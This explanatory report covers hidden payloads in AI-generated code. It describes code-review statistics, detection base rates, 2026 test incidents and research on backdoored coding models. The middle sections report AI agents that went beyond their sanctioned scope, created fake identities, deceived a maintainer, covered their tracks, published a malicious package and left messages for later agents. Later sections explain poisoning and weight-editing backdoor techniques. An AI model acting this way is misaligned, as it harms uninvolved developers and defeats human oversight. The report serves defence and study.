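# Hidden payloads in AI-generated code and how well they are caught

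## What is a hidden payload in code, and how is catching one measured?

A hidden payload is content that a human attacker or an AI system deliberately puts into a program's code, or into the files that accompany it, in a way meant to keep anyone checking the code from noticing it. Programmers have worried about such content for decades. The newer worry is that AI systems now write a large share of new software, often faster than people can read it, and that the code stays in use long after the session that produced it ends. Payloads are hard to find because well-hidden ones look like ordinary code and because almost every change a reviewer sees is harmless.

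### From a session to a running program

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a feature to a project. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. The agent opens the relevant files, edits some of them, runs the project's tests and repeats this until the tests pass. The developer may or may not watch the edits. The agent then saves its work as a commit, a labelled snapshot in the project's history, and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it becomes part of the project.

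Most scrutiny of a change happens at the pull request. Automatic checks usually come first. Tests run the code, static analysis inspects it without running it, and in a growing number of projects an AI reviewer (a language model used to judge whether a change is safe) comments on it. A human colleague may then read the added and removed lines. Finally, a maintainer, who has authority to accept changes, merges the change into the project. The human reviewer and the maintainer are often the same person, and some changes are merged without a second reader.

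After the merge, a build process turns the source code into a program that people can run, usually pulling in packages from other projects. The project publishes the program, and other developers and companies install it, often through tools that fetch updates automatically. Few of them read the source. They rely on upstream reviewers to have read it, which makes a supply-chain attack worthwhile because the attacker reaches victims through software they already trust and install.

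By this time the session is over, and in most set-ups the agent's working memory is gone. The code remains because nobody removes working code without a reason. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines in 182 open-source repositories (a repository is a project's stored code and its history) between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted each one. Overall, agents' lines were changed or deleted at about the same rate as human lines, though projects differed widely. People therefore do not treat AI-written code as a disposable draft. Even a deleted line normally survives in the project's history, where anyone with a full copy can recover it. Later coding agents also read the existing files before they edit them, so code from one session becomes input to another.

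### Backdoors, instructions and encoded data

A latent backdoor changes what a program does only when some condition holds. Until then the program behaves correctly, so it passes every test that does not meet the condition.

A hidden payload can also be an instruction to another AI system, placed in a comment, a document or a configuration file. The running program may ignore this text completely. It causes harm when a coding agent reads it, mistakes it for a legitimate instruction and acts on it with whatever access its user has granted.

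Encoded data, such as a stolen password or a message, does nothing when the program runs, so no test of the program's behaviour will fail because of it. It stays in the project until a person or program that knows where to look reads it.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) helps explain why these payloads differ so much in how they come to light. It describes a customer who gives private data to a service program written by someone else. If the program does its job badly, the customer can point to wrong outputs, but if it leaks the data to the program's owner, there is generally no sign of it. A backdoor that has fired is like the wrong outputs because someone can observe the misbehaviour, while encoded data is like the leak.

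Lampson sorted the ways information can leak out of such a program into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. Storage is anything the service can write and an outsider can read, at once or "at some later time". A legitimate channel is one the service needs for its work, like the bill it sends, in which it could encode extra information. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all". Lampson's example was the load a program puts on the computer, which another program running at the same time can measure. The term "covert channel" is now used more loosely for any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, including stored files.

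A signal sent through the load on a computer is brief, so the receiver has to be watching when it is sent. Stored code lasts, like the files in Lampson's examples, so sender and receiver never need to be active at the same time. Like the bill, code also has an honest purpose that can hide a message, and copying, archiving and reading it are normal. Its author makes many choices that don't affect what the program does, and any free choice can in principle carry information. In this sense code is a durable covert channel, and the receiver could be a person, a different AI system or a later session of the same model.

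Lampson did not expect anyone to find a rigorous way of identifying every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. In the note, he suggested limiting how much the channels can carry, which is less demanding than closing them all. The counterpart for code is normalisation, which rewrites the code into a standard form and so removes differences that do not affect what it does. A defender can do this without knowing whether the code contains a message.

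### Intent and accident

A hidden payload is a flaw that someone put in the code deliberately, whereas an ordinary vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can exploit. Either can let an intruder into a system, and both need to be repaired. After finding a hidden payload, the project also needs to search everything else the same author contributed and probably end that author's access.

Underhanded code is readable source code that looks correct but misbehaves by design, and it can pass for an honest mistake if someone finds it. Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, distinguished it from obfuscated code, which is obviously hard to understand and which a reviewer can reject for that reason alone. Wheeler collected public samples, many of them from competitions such as the Underhanded C Contest, and noticed that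 they often exploited errors that programmers in the language already make by accident. An attacker's 2003 attempt to subvert Linux relied on a one-character difference that would have looked like a slip if the line had come from a trusted contributor.

The code alone may therefore not show what its author intended. Evidence of intent has to come from the author's other changes, the account that submitted them, and any record kept of the session. When the author is an AI model, the same insecure line could appear because the training data contained thousands like it, because an attacker tampered with that data to produce such lines (data poisoning), or because the model was pursuing a goal its user did not share.

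A hidden payload can also pass for an honest mistake, and AI-written code seems to contain plenty of those. Xia and Miller found that it received corrective maintenance at a 46% higher rate than human code and introduced more security weaknesses when projects merged it. A reviewer who sees careless errors every week has less reason to suspect that the next one is deliberate. But a check that finds a given mistake will also find a deliberate copy of it.

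### How much AI writes and how much people read

The largest reported shares of AI-generated code come from companies that build AI. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it; the share was a little over a quarter in late 2024. The review also reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week containing no human-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

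The best indicator for the wider world is GitHub, which hosts a very large number of software projects. More than 40% of its pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million such requests in one month.

Researchers who look for traces of AI in public code find much less. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributed 6.7% of the non-bot activity in its sample of projects to AI in March 2026, up from 1.6% three months earlier. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests at leading open-source AI projects by mid-2026. They call this a minimum, because developers can use AI on their own machines without leaving a trace. The figures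 also measure different things (lines, commits, pull requests), and companies that sell AI have a reason to quote high ones. It seems safe to say that AI writes most new code at Google and the leading AI laboratories. Its share elsewhere is lower and uncertain, but rising fast.

Bodkin and colleagues offer the most direct measurement of how much of this code people read, based on between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use had at least one formal review by a human other than the author, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. Review did fall among what they call fleet operators, accounts that merge 300 or more pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts'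 changes in early 2024 and under 30% in 2026 (40% when the analysis follows a constant set of active repositories).

A formal review can also be very brief. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with AI use and to 46% for other changes. A fall of that size in two years suggests that reviewers are reading less closely, although a line without comments may still have been read. In data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that adopting coding agents led to longer review times and more comments per review. These results can both hold if changes have grown, so that each one draws more comments in total but fewer per line. The populations also differ, since Chen and Stratton studied commercial firms and the per-line figures come from open-source AI projects.

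Companies are handing part of code review to AI. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the numbers deserve some caution, but Anthropic describes a similar trend. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) relays customers' complaints that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads", and says the company runs its AI reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests. The programmer Simon Willison, who interviewed members of the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in July 2026, reports that they still review critical changes by hand but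 increasingly leave the "outer layers" to automated review. By October the team was saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

### Detection rates and false alarms

Two numbers measure how well any check works, whether the checker is a person, a static-analysis tool or an AI reviewer. The detection rate is the share of hidden payloads that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that it flags. These are percentages of different groups, and in real projects harmless changes vastly outnumber hidden payloads.

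If a project receives 100,000 changes, 10 of them malicious, a check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 9 of the malicious changes and misses one. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless changes, which is about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,009 alarms, 9 are real, or about one in 112.

In general, if *p* is the share of changes that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

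*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on *f*. Raising the detection rate in the example to 100% gives 10 real alarms in 1,010, which hardly helps the person reviewing them. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead gives 9 real alarms in 109. For half of the alarms to be real, the check could flag only about one harmless change in 11,000.

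Experiments seldom look like this, because researchers need enough payloads to measure anything. The same check gives a very different impression on a test set in which half of the samples are malicious:

| | Balanced test set | Working project |
|---|---|---|
| Changes examined | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Changes with a payload | 50,000 | 10 |
| Payloads flagged (90%) | 45,000 | 9 |
| Harmless changes flagged (1%) | 500 | about 1,000 |
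| Share of alarms that are real | 98.9% | 0.9% |

The rate of 10 malicious changes in 100,000 is an assumption. Nobody knows the true rate, because nobody has a list of the malicious changes in real projects, as researchers do for the payloads they plant. If malicious changes are rarer, the share of alarms that are real falls almost in proportion. Even if all 110 million pull requests that agents drafted in September 2026 had been harmless, a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 1.1 million alarms.

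Someone also has to review the alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,009 alarms to find nine payloads takes about 168 hours, or four working weeks. The reviewer also has to recognise the payloads. If they correctly identify six of the nine and dismiss the other three as false alarms, only 60% of all payloads are caught, even though the check flagged 90%.

A detection rate is of little use to a defender without a false-alarm rate, preferably one measured on ordinary code from working projects. The detection rate also depends on whether human reviewers knew there was something to find, and on whether a "detection" meant identifying the payload or only objecting to the change that contained it. Accidental vulnerabilities complicate the count, because flagging one is a false alarm in a test for payloads but may still be useful to the project. Finally, a measured rate applies to the payloads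 that the experimenters planted, and an attacker who can try the same check in advance will choose payloads that it misses.

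## Have AI agents already tried to slip malicious code into real projects?

AI agents have tried to slip malicious code into real projects at least twice, and in one case real machines installed it. Both attempts happened during security tests in which testers asked a model to break into a practice target and left it connected to the internet, once on purpose and once by mistake. Nobody had asked it to attack an outside software project.

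### The July 2026 incident

The first attempt took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI did 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

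AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking activity. It had not told the agents to stay away from outside systems or avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

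Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the total overstates the number of independent attempts.

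That agent decided to solve the challenge with a supply-chain attack. It picked a publicly used open-source project on GitHub, researched its maintainers and opened a pull request containing malicious code. It then used several fake identities it had created to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent files and messages directly to real people to get them to run malicious code, and planted instructions for other people's coding agents. Anthropic later called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

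### Who caught it

Despite the fake accounts, the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected the pull request. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in an environment built to isolate malicious software.

AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to interact with GitHub. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the pull request and ended every run within an hour of the alert. But AISI had nothing in place to watch the evaluation as it ran, and the unsanctioned activity had been going on for about three days before the alert.

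The maintainer's refusal protected one project, but the agent might have tried again if the network alert had not stopped it. A maintainer can reject a change and block an account, but cannot switch off the system behind it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it judged that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

One refusal is very weak evidence of how often maintainers would catch such a change. Unlike an ordinary project, AISI had a transcript of every run and could count the attempts afterwards. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it had missed.

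### Messages left for later agents

During the same evaluation, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. According to AISI, later agents found and used these.

This is probably the clearest recorded case of information passing between AI sessions through a code platform. AISI was assessing the agents independently, but GitHub served as their shared memory, or storage in Lampson's terms. The agents needed no special method to send or receive the information, because coding agents normally search and read GitHub as part of their work.

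The messages were public, and the incident is not evidence that agents encode messages so that people cannot read them. AISI and GitHub had to remove what the agent had left on the platform, because stopping it was not enough. A project that rejects a malicious pull request from an agent may also need to remove comments, accounts and files from the same source, which another agent could otherwise pick up.

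### A malicious package that real machines installed

In the second case, the code did get through. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises built by a partner firm. A configuration error had given the models internet access, even though the prompts described them as having none.

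The most serious of the four cases also involved Mythos 5. The model registered an account on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

Much of the difference from the AISI case comes from how the code reached its victims. A pull request needs a maintainer's approval, but anyone with a PyPI account can publish a new package, so no maintainer could refuse this one. Anthropic found the attack only later, when it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which a model might have reached the internet.

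Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model produces before it acts) that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also edited what the model had seen and restarted it from points in the transcript. Clearer signs of the real internet made it more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue, and noted that one of its newer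 monitors would have missed the incident because the model's stated reasons were persuasive.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents in its own four incidents. The AISI incident, which this assessment did not cover, involved both. That makes it more worrying for anyone looking for a payload, even though the attack failed.

### What the models said and what they did

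In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a closer study of why Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access, starting just before the model submitted its malicious change. They gave the model a compaction summary, a condensed record that lets a model continue a long task after its working memory has filled up. They made up to 16 edits to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue the task or asked it direct questions about the situation.

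After about four edits adding information about the likely harm, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when left to get on with the task, it still continued with the attack, either preparing it or carrying it out, in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

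Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions in which, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

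The researchers suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A simpler possibility, compatible with the first, is that the model doesn't think about harm unless a question raises it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Either way, a model's answers about an attack are a poor guide to whether it will carry one out.

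Models gave various reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. In the most common kind, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers keep such a file. Another was the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution and the other routes looked blocked, so attacking the maintainer had to be the intended one. Mythos 5 sometimes also cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

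All of Mythos 5's invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and that the model was allowed to continue. If the model had simply been bad at weighing evidence, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. It also produced more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain the pattern. The researchers call it "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task. They describe their evidence for that cause as indirect, since they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

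### How often models attack in simulation

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, with other language models standing in for the outside world. Each scenario gave the model a hacking challenge with a defined target, a record of failed attempts to solve it, and what appeared to be internet access. The researchers recorded how far each run went towards a supply-chain attack on an uninvolved project.

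| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
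| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried to deliver an attack at least once, so the behaviour is not limited to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic's models. The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried, but it mostly cited practical difficulties when it held back, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

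None of these percentages measures how common such attacks are among the pull requests maintainers receive, because the researchers generated the scenarios with guidance on what was likely to bring out the behaviour. That is a sensible way to study something rare, but it can't show how often it happens in real projects.

There are two sets of figures for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, reports that AISI initially found unsanctioned attacks in 60 of 499 samples (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI then made the simulation more realistic. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found that the model tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of samples in this new version, compared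 with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The simulated attacks resembled the July incident, with fake identities and misleading pull requests. In some, the model used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

Souly and colleagues also looked at what happened when GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in the ten scenarios that had most often led it to attack. It asked about a specific action in 82% of these runs, and each time an automated reply told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. Adding a sentence to the instructions to say that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced attacks in these scenarios from 26 of 50 samples to 4 of 49. Companies that leave agents to work unattended often use automatic replies like this, so stating the scope clearly at the start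 seems worthwhile.

The main doubt about all of these numbers is whether GPT-6 Astra believed there was anyone to harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, since the test was a simulation, that its tool results were fabricated. It may attack more readily when it thinks nothing is real. The attack rate rose in a more convincing simulation, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but the comparison is weak because the two versions of the test may differ in other respects. The model was also unreliable at judging what was real. In one case it cited a string as evidence of fakery, claiming it had 63 characters when it had the correct 64.

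### Why newer models attacked less

Anthropic's later models look far safer than Mythos 5 in AISI's table. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to newer models being better at recognising when they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

In its September assessment, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models over time, with the lowest rates in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It suggested that training might explain some of this improvement, because biased reasoning fell on a held-out test when it added more exercises aimed at good behaviour to a model's training. It could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

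Järviniemi and colleagues were not confident that the drop in attacks came from better alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be an alignment test, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. A model that recognises such a test has a reason to behave well, which could make the newer models look safer than they are. The problem with GPT-6 Astra was different, because a belief that the victims were fake could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

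Anthropic's training experiment is the better kind of evidence, because it changed one thing and measured the effect. But it measured biased reasoning, not attacks on outside projects, and it does not show that the newer models would behave equally well when they do not suspect a test. In Anthropic's own re-creation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, those two newer models tried to deliver an attack in 1% of runs or fewer. The two tests counted different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the newer models' behaviour depends heavily on the situation. It seems reasonable to believe that some of the improvement is real, but not to rely on the lowest figures.

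### Ordinary coding work

In both real cases, the model had instructions to break into something but attacked the wrong target. A coding agent that hid a payload while fixing a bug for its user would have to depart much further from its task. Anthropic considers behaviour like that seen in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI reports no clear sign that anything like its own incident has happened outside testing. The cases do show that current models can mount a supply-chain attack, and that some will deceive a human reviewer without being told to when they think it serves their task.

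The missing safeguards also limit the comparison with normal use. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the three of its incidents that it examined in depth, including the PyPI attack. But iTnews reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation to organisations doing defensive security work, comes without those classifiers. For these users, one of AISI's test conditions is close to normal use.

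After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as those four. The transcripts were mostly from training and testing, so they provide little evidence about what happens when customers use the models.

OpenAI tested its models on work closer to everyday coding, using 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had GPT-6 Astra redo that step with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 tasks, about one in 1,600, for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It raised 73 such flags for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The monitor found no case of a model pursuing a broader misaligned plan.

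OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of this result, but AISI found that Astra attacked outside projects several times as often as Sol. Both findings can be right, since a model may behave better on office coding tasks and worse on a hacking challenge it cannot solve. The four serious examples that OpenAI published involve unauthorised access, excessive permissions and a bypassed deployment safeguard, and none is a hidden payload. But OpenAI's exercise replayed only the last step of each task, so it could not capture a many-step campaign like the one in July. It also counted only what the monitor detected, and the monitor might have missed a payload that looked like an honest mistake.

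## Can a coding model be made to write backdoors its user did not ask for?

Researchers have repeatedly built models that write normal code in most situations and sabotage it in a situation chosen beforehand. The agents in the UK tests attacked outside projects while pursuing a task they had been given, whereas a model with a backdoor can harm a user who gave it clear instructions for an ordinary task. It is much less certain that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a model developers actually use. An October 2026 study raised that suspicion about Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, but its evidence falls well short of showing sabotage.

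A backdoor in a model is a learned behaviour that appears only under some condition, called the trigger. It is harder to inspect than a backdoor in a program because a reviewer can read source code line by line, but not a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set in training that its behaviour depends on.

### How a model acquires a backdoor

Data poisoning is one way to try to make a coding model write backdoors. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text and code, much of it scraped from the public web. They then fine-tune it on smaller, more selective datasets to make it a useful assistant or agent. Someone who gets examples into either collection can try to teach the model, for example, to answer a certain kind of request in a certain insecure way.

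Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested poisoning at the earlier pretraining stage by training three small models from scratch, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the backdoor survived later training on clean data. The largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally on clean inputs. The attack still succeeded occasionally when only one part in 200,000 of the pretraining data was poisoned. It worked better in larger models, but three sizes, all far below those of leading models, are too few to establish a trend.

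An attacker who can change a finished model's file doesn't need to poison any data. Many companies download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run or modify, and often choose a version fine-tuned by a third party. The attacker can publish such a version or break into the storage where a company keeps its own copy.

A model can also pick up a harmful association by accident, with no attacker involved. If the code in its training data happens to be worse in projects of a certain kind, the model may write worse code whenever a prompt resembles those projects. A user could see the same behaviour as with a planted backdoor.

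### Why ordinary tests miss it

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a harmless demonstration in which its author trained models to repair vulnerabilities correctly in code from normal projects. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the models still made the correct repair but also added one unnecessary line. A company could test such a model on thousands of repairs in its own projects and find nothing wrong. The models recognised the kernel from its general context, so there was no secret word for a defender to search for.

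If the trigger is present in a fraction *q* of the tasks a tester might choose, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If one task in 10,000 contains the trigger, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of not including it, and the tester would need roughly 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including it at least once. An attacker can also choose a trigger that no standard benchmark contains, and then running more of the same tests does not help.

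A tester who happens to use the trigger may still miss the sabotage, because it is easily mistaken for an accidental error. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of four leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 200 coding tasks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task tested for. A company that sells application security funded the study, though it said it had no influence on the tests or conclusions.

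### Sleeper Agents and the search for triggers

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment (2024) made this problem widely known. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave another. The models kept doing this after standard safety training. Adversarial training, which looks for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

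The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often models acquire them in practice. But it means a company can't assume that its own safety training will remove a backdoor from a model it has downloaded. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites the failure of safety training as a reason to develop new defences.

Microsoft researchers built a scanner to detect backdoored models. According to AI News, it first gets the model to leak training data, then looks for recurring fragments, reconstructs possible triggers from them and classifies the results. It also looks for signs that the model is processing the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, as backdoored models seem to do. The researchers tried the scanner on 47 models with planted backdoors, some of which inserted vulnerabilities into code. The scanner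 requires running the model but not retraining it, so it is practical to use before deployment. It can only work if there is a trigger to reconstruct, and a fixed phrase is presumably easier to recover than a general context like the one in AISLE's demonstration.

### Microsoft's November 2026 findings

Microsoft published more research on backdoored agents in November 2026. These backdoors make an agent run an attacker's command before there is a pull request to review. An attacker who can run commands on a developer's machine may also be able to change the project's code.

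A technique called Lazarus plants a backdoor by editing the model file directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, was enough. The technique needs no retraining, and the altered model behaves normally in standard safety evaluations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, notes that the attacker needs write access to the model's weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide. Companies that train their own models are therefore exposed too. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

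Two days later, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, known as remote code execution. Three of the researchers also worked with Northeastern University on a more detailed study, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned two open-weight models on poisoned examples and tested them in three widely used harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a user's files and command line. In the most successful set-up, the backdoor worked 96.2% of the time.

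The poisoned models could score higher than the clean originals on standard benchmarks. Good scores therefore don't show that a downloaded model is safe, and they give developers a reason to choose the poisoned version. The researchers could also restrict a backdoor to one harness, so a company that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another may miss the backdoor during testing.

Microsoft's main recommendation is to compare every checkpoint with the base model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few. Pogorelec reports that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, added that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model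 is safe".

This comparison is well suited to a file edited by hand. It is probably less useful against poisoned fine-tuning, which would also change weights throughout the model. If the poison entered during pretraining, as in Zhang's experiment, the original model has the backdoor too, so the comparison would not reveal it. Knowing where a model came from protects a company from tampering after release, but not from a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

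The remaining defences limit the damage. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated sandboxes, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Syros and colleagues also recommend screening a model's behaviour in the harness where it will work. Sandboxes and restricted permissions can help even if nobody has found the backdoor. They protect much better against malicious commands than against malicious code, because a coding agent needs permission to edit the project and its code leaves the sandbox when someone merges the change.

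### Recovering what the attacker planted

Researchers have developed more general ways to look for a backdoor in a model. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers to an input that could have caused them. Suppose a model labels code as "vulnerable" or "safe". For each label *y*, the defender searches for a short piece of text *t* that, when added to clean samples *x*, makes the model give that label. Formally, the search minimises the average of

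loss(*f*(*x* + *t*), *y*)

over the clean samples, where *f* is the model and the loss is small when its answer is close to *y*. If the search finds it far easier to push samples towards "safe" than towards "vulnerable", an attacker may have planted a shortcut to "safe", and *t* is an approximation of the trigger.

A defender can try both labels of a two-label model, but a model that writes code has an unlimited number of possible outputs, and the defender does not know which one the attacker wanted. BAIT, a scanner for general language models, therefore tries to recover the attacker's target output rather than the trigger. It relies on the observation that a backdoored model, given the first token of the target (a token is a word or piece of a word), will often produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of clean prompts and treats a continuation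 that hardly changes from prompt to prompt as suspicious.

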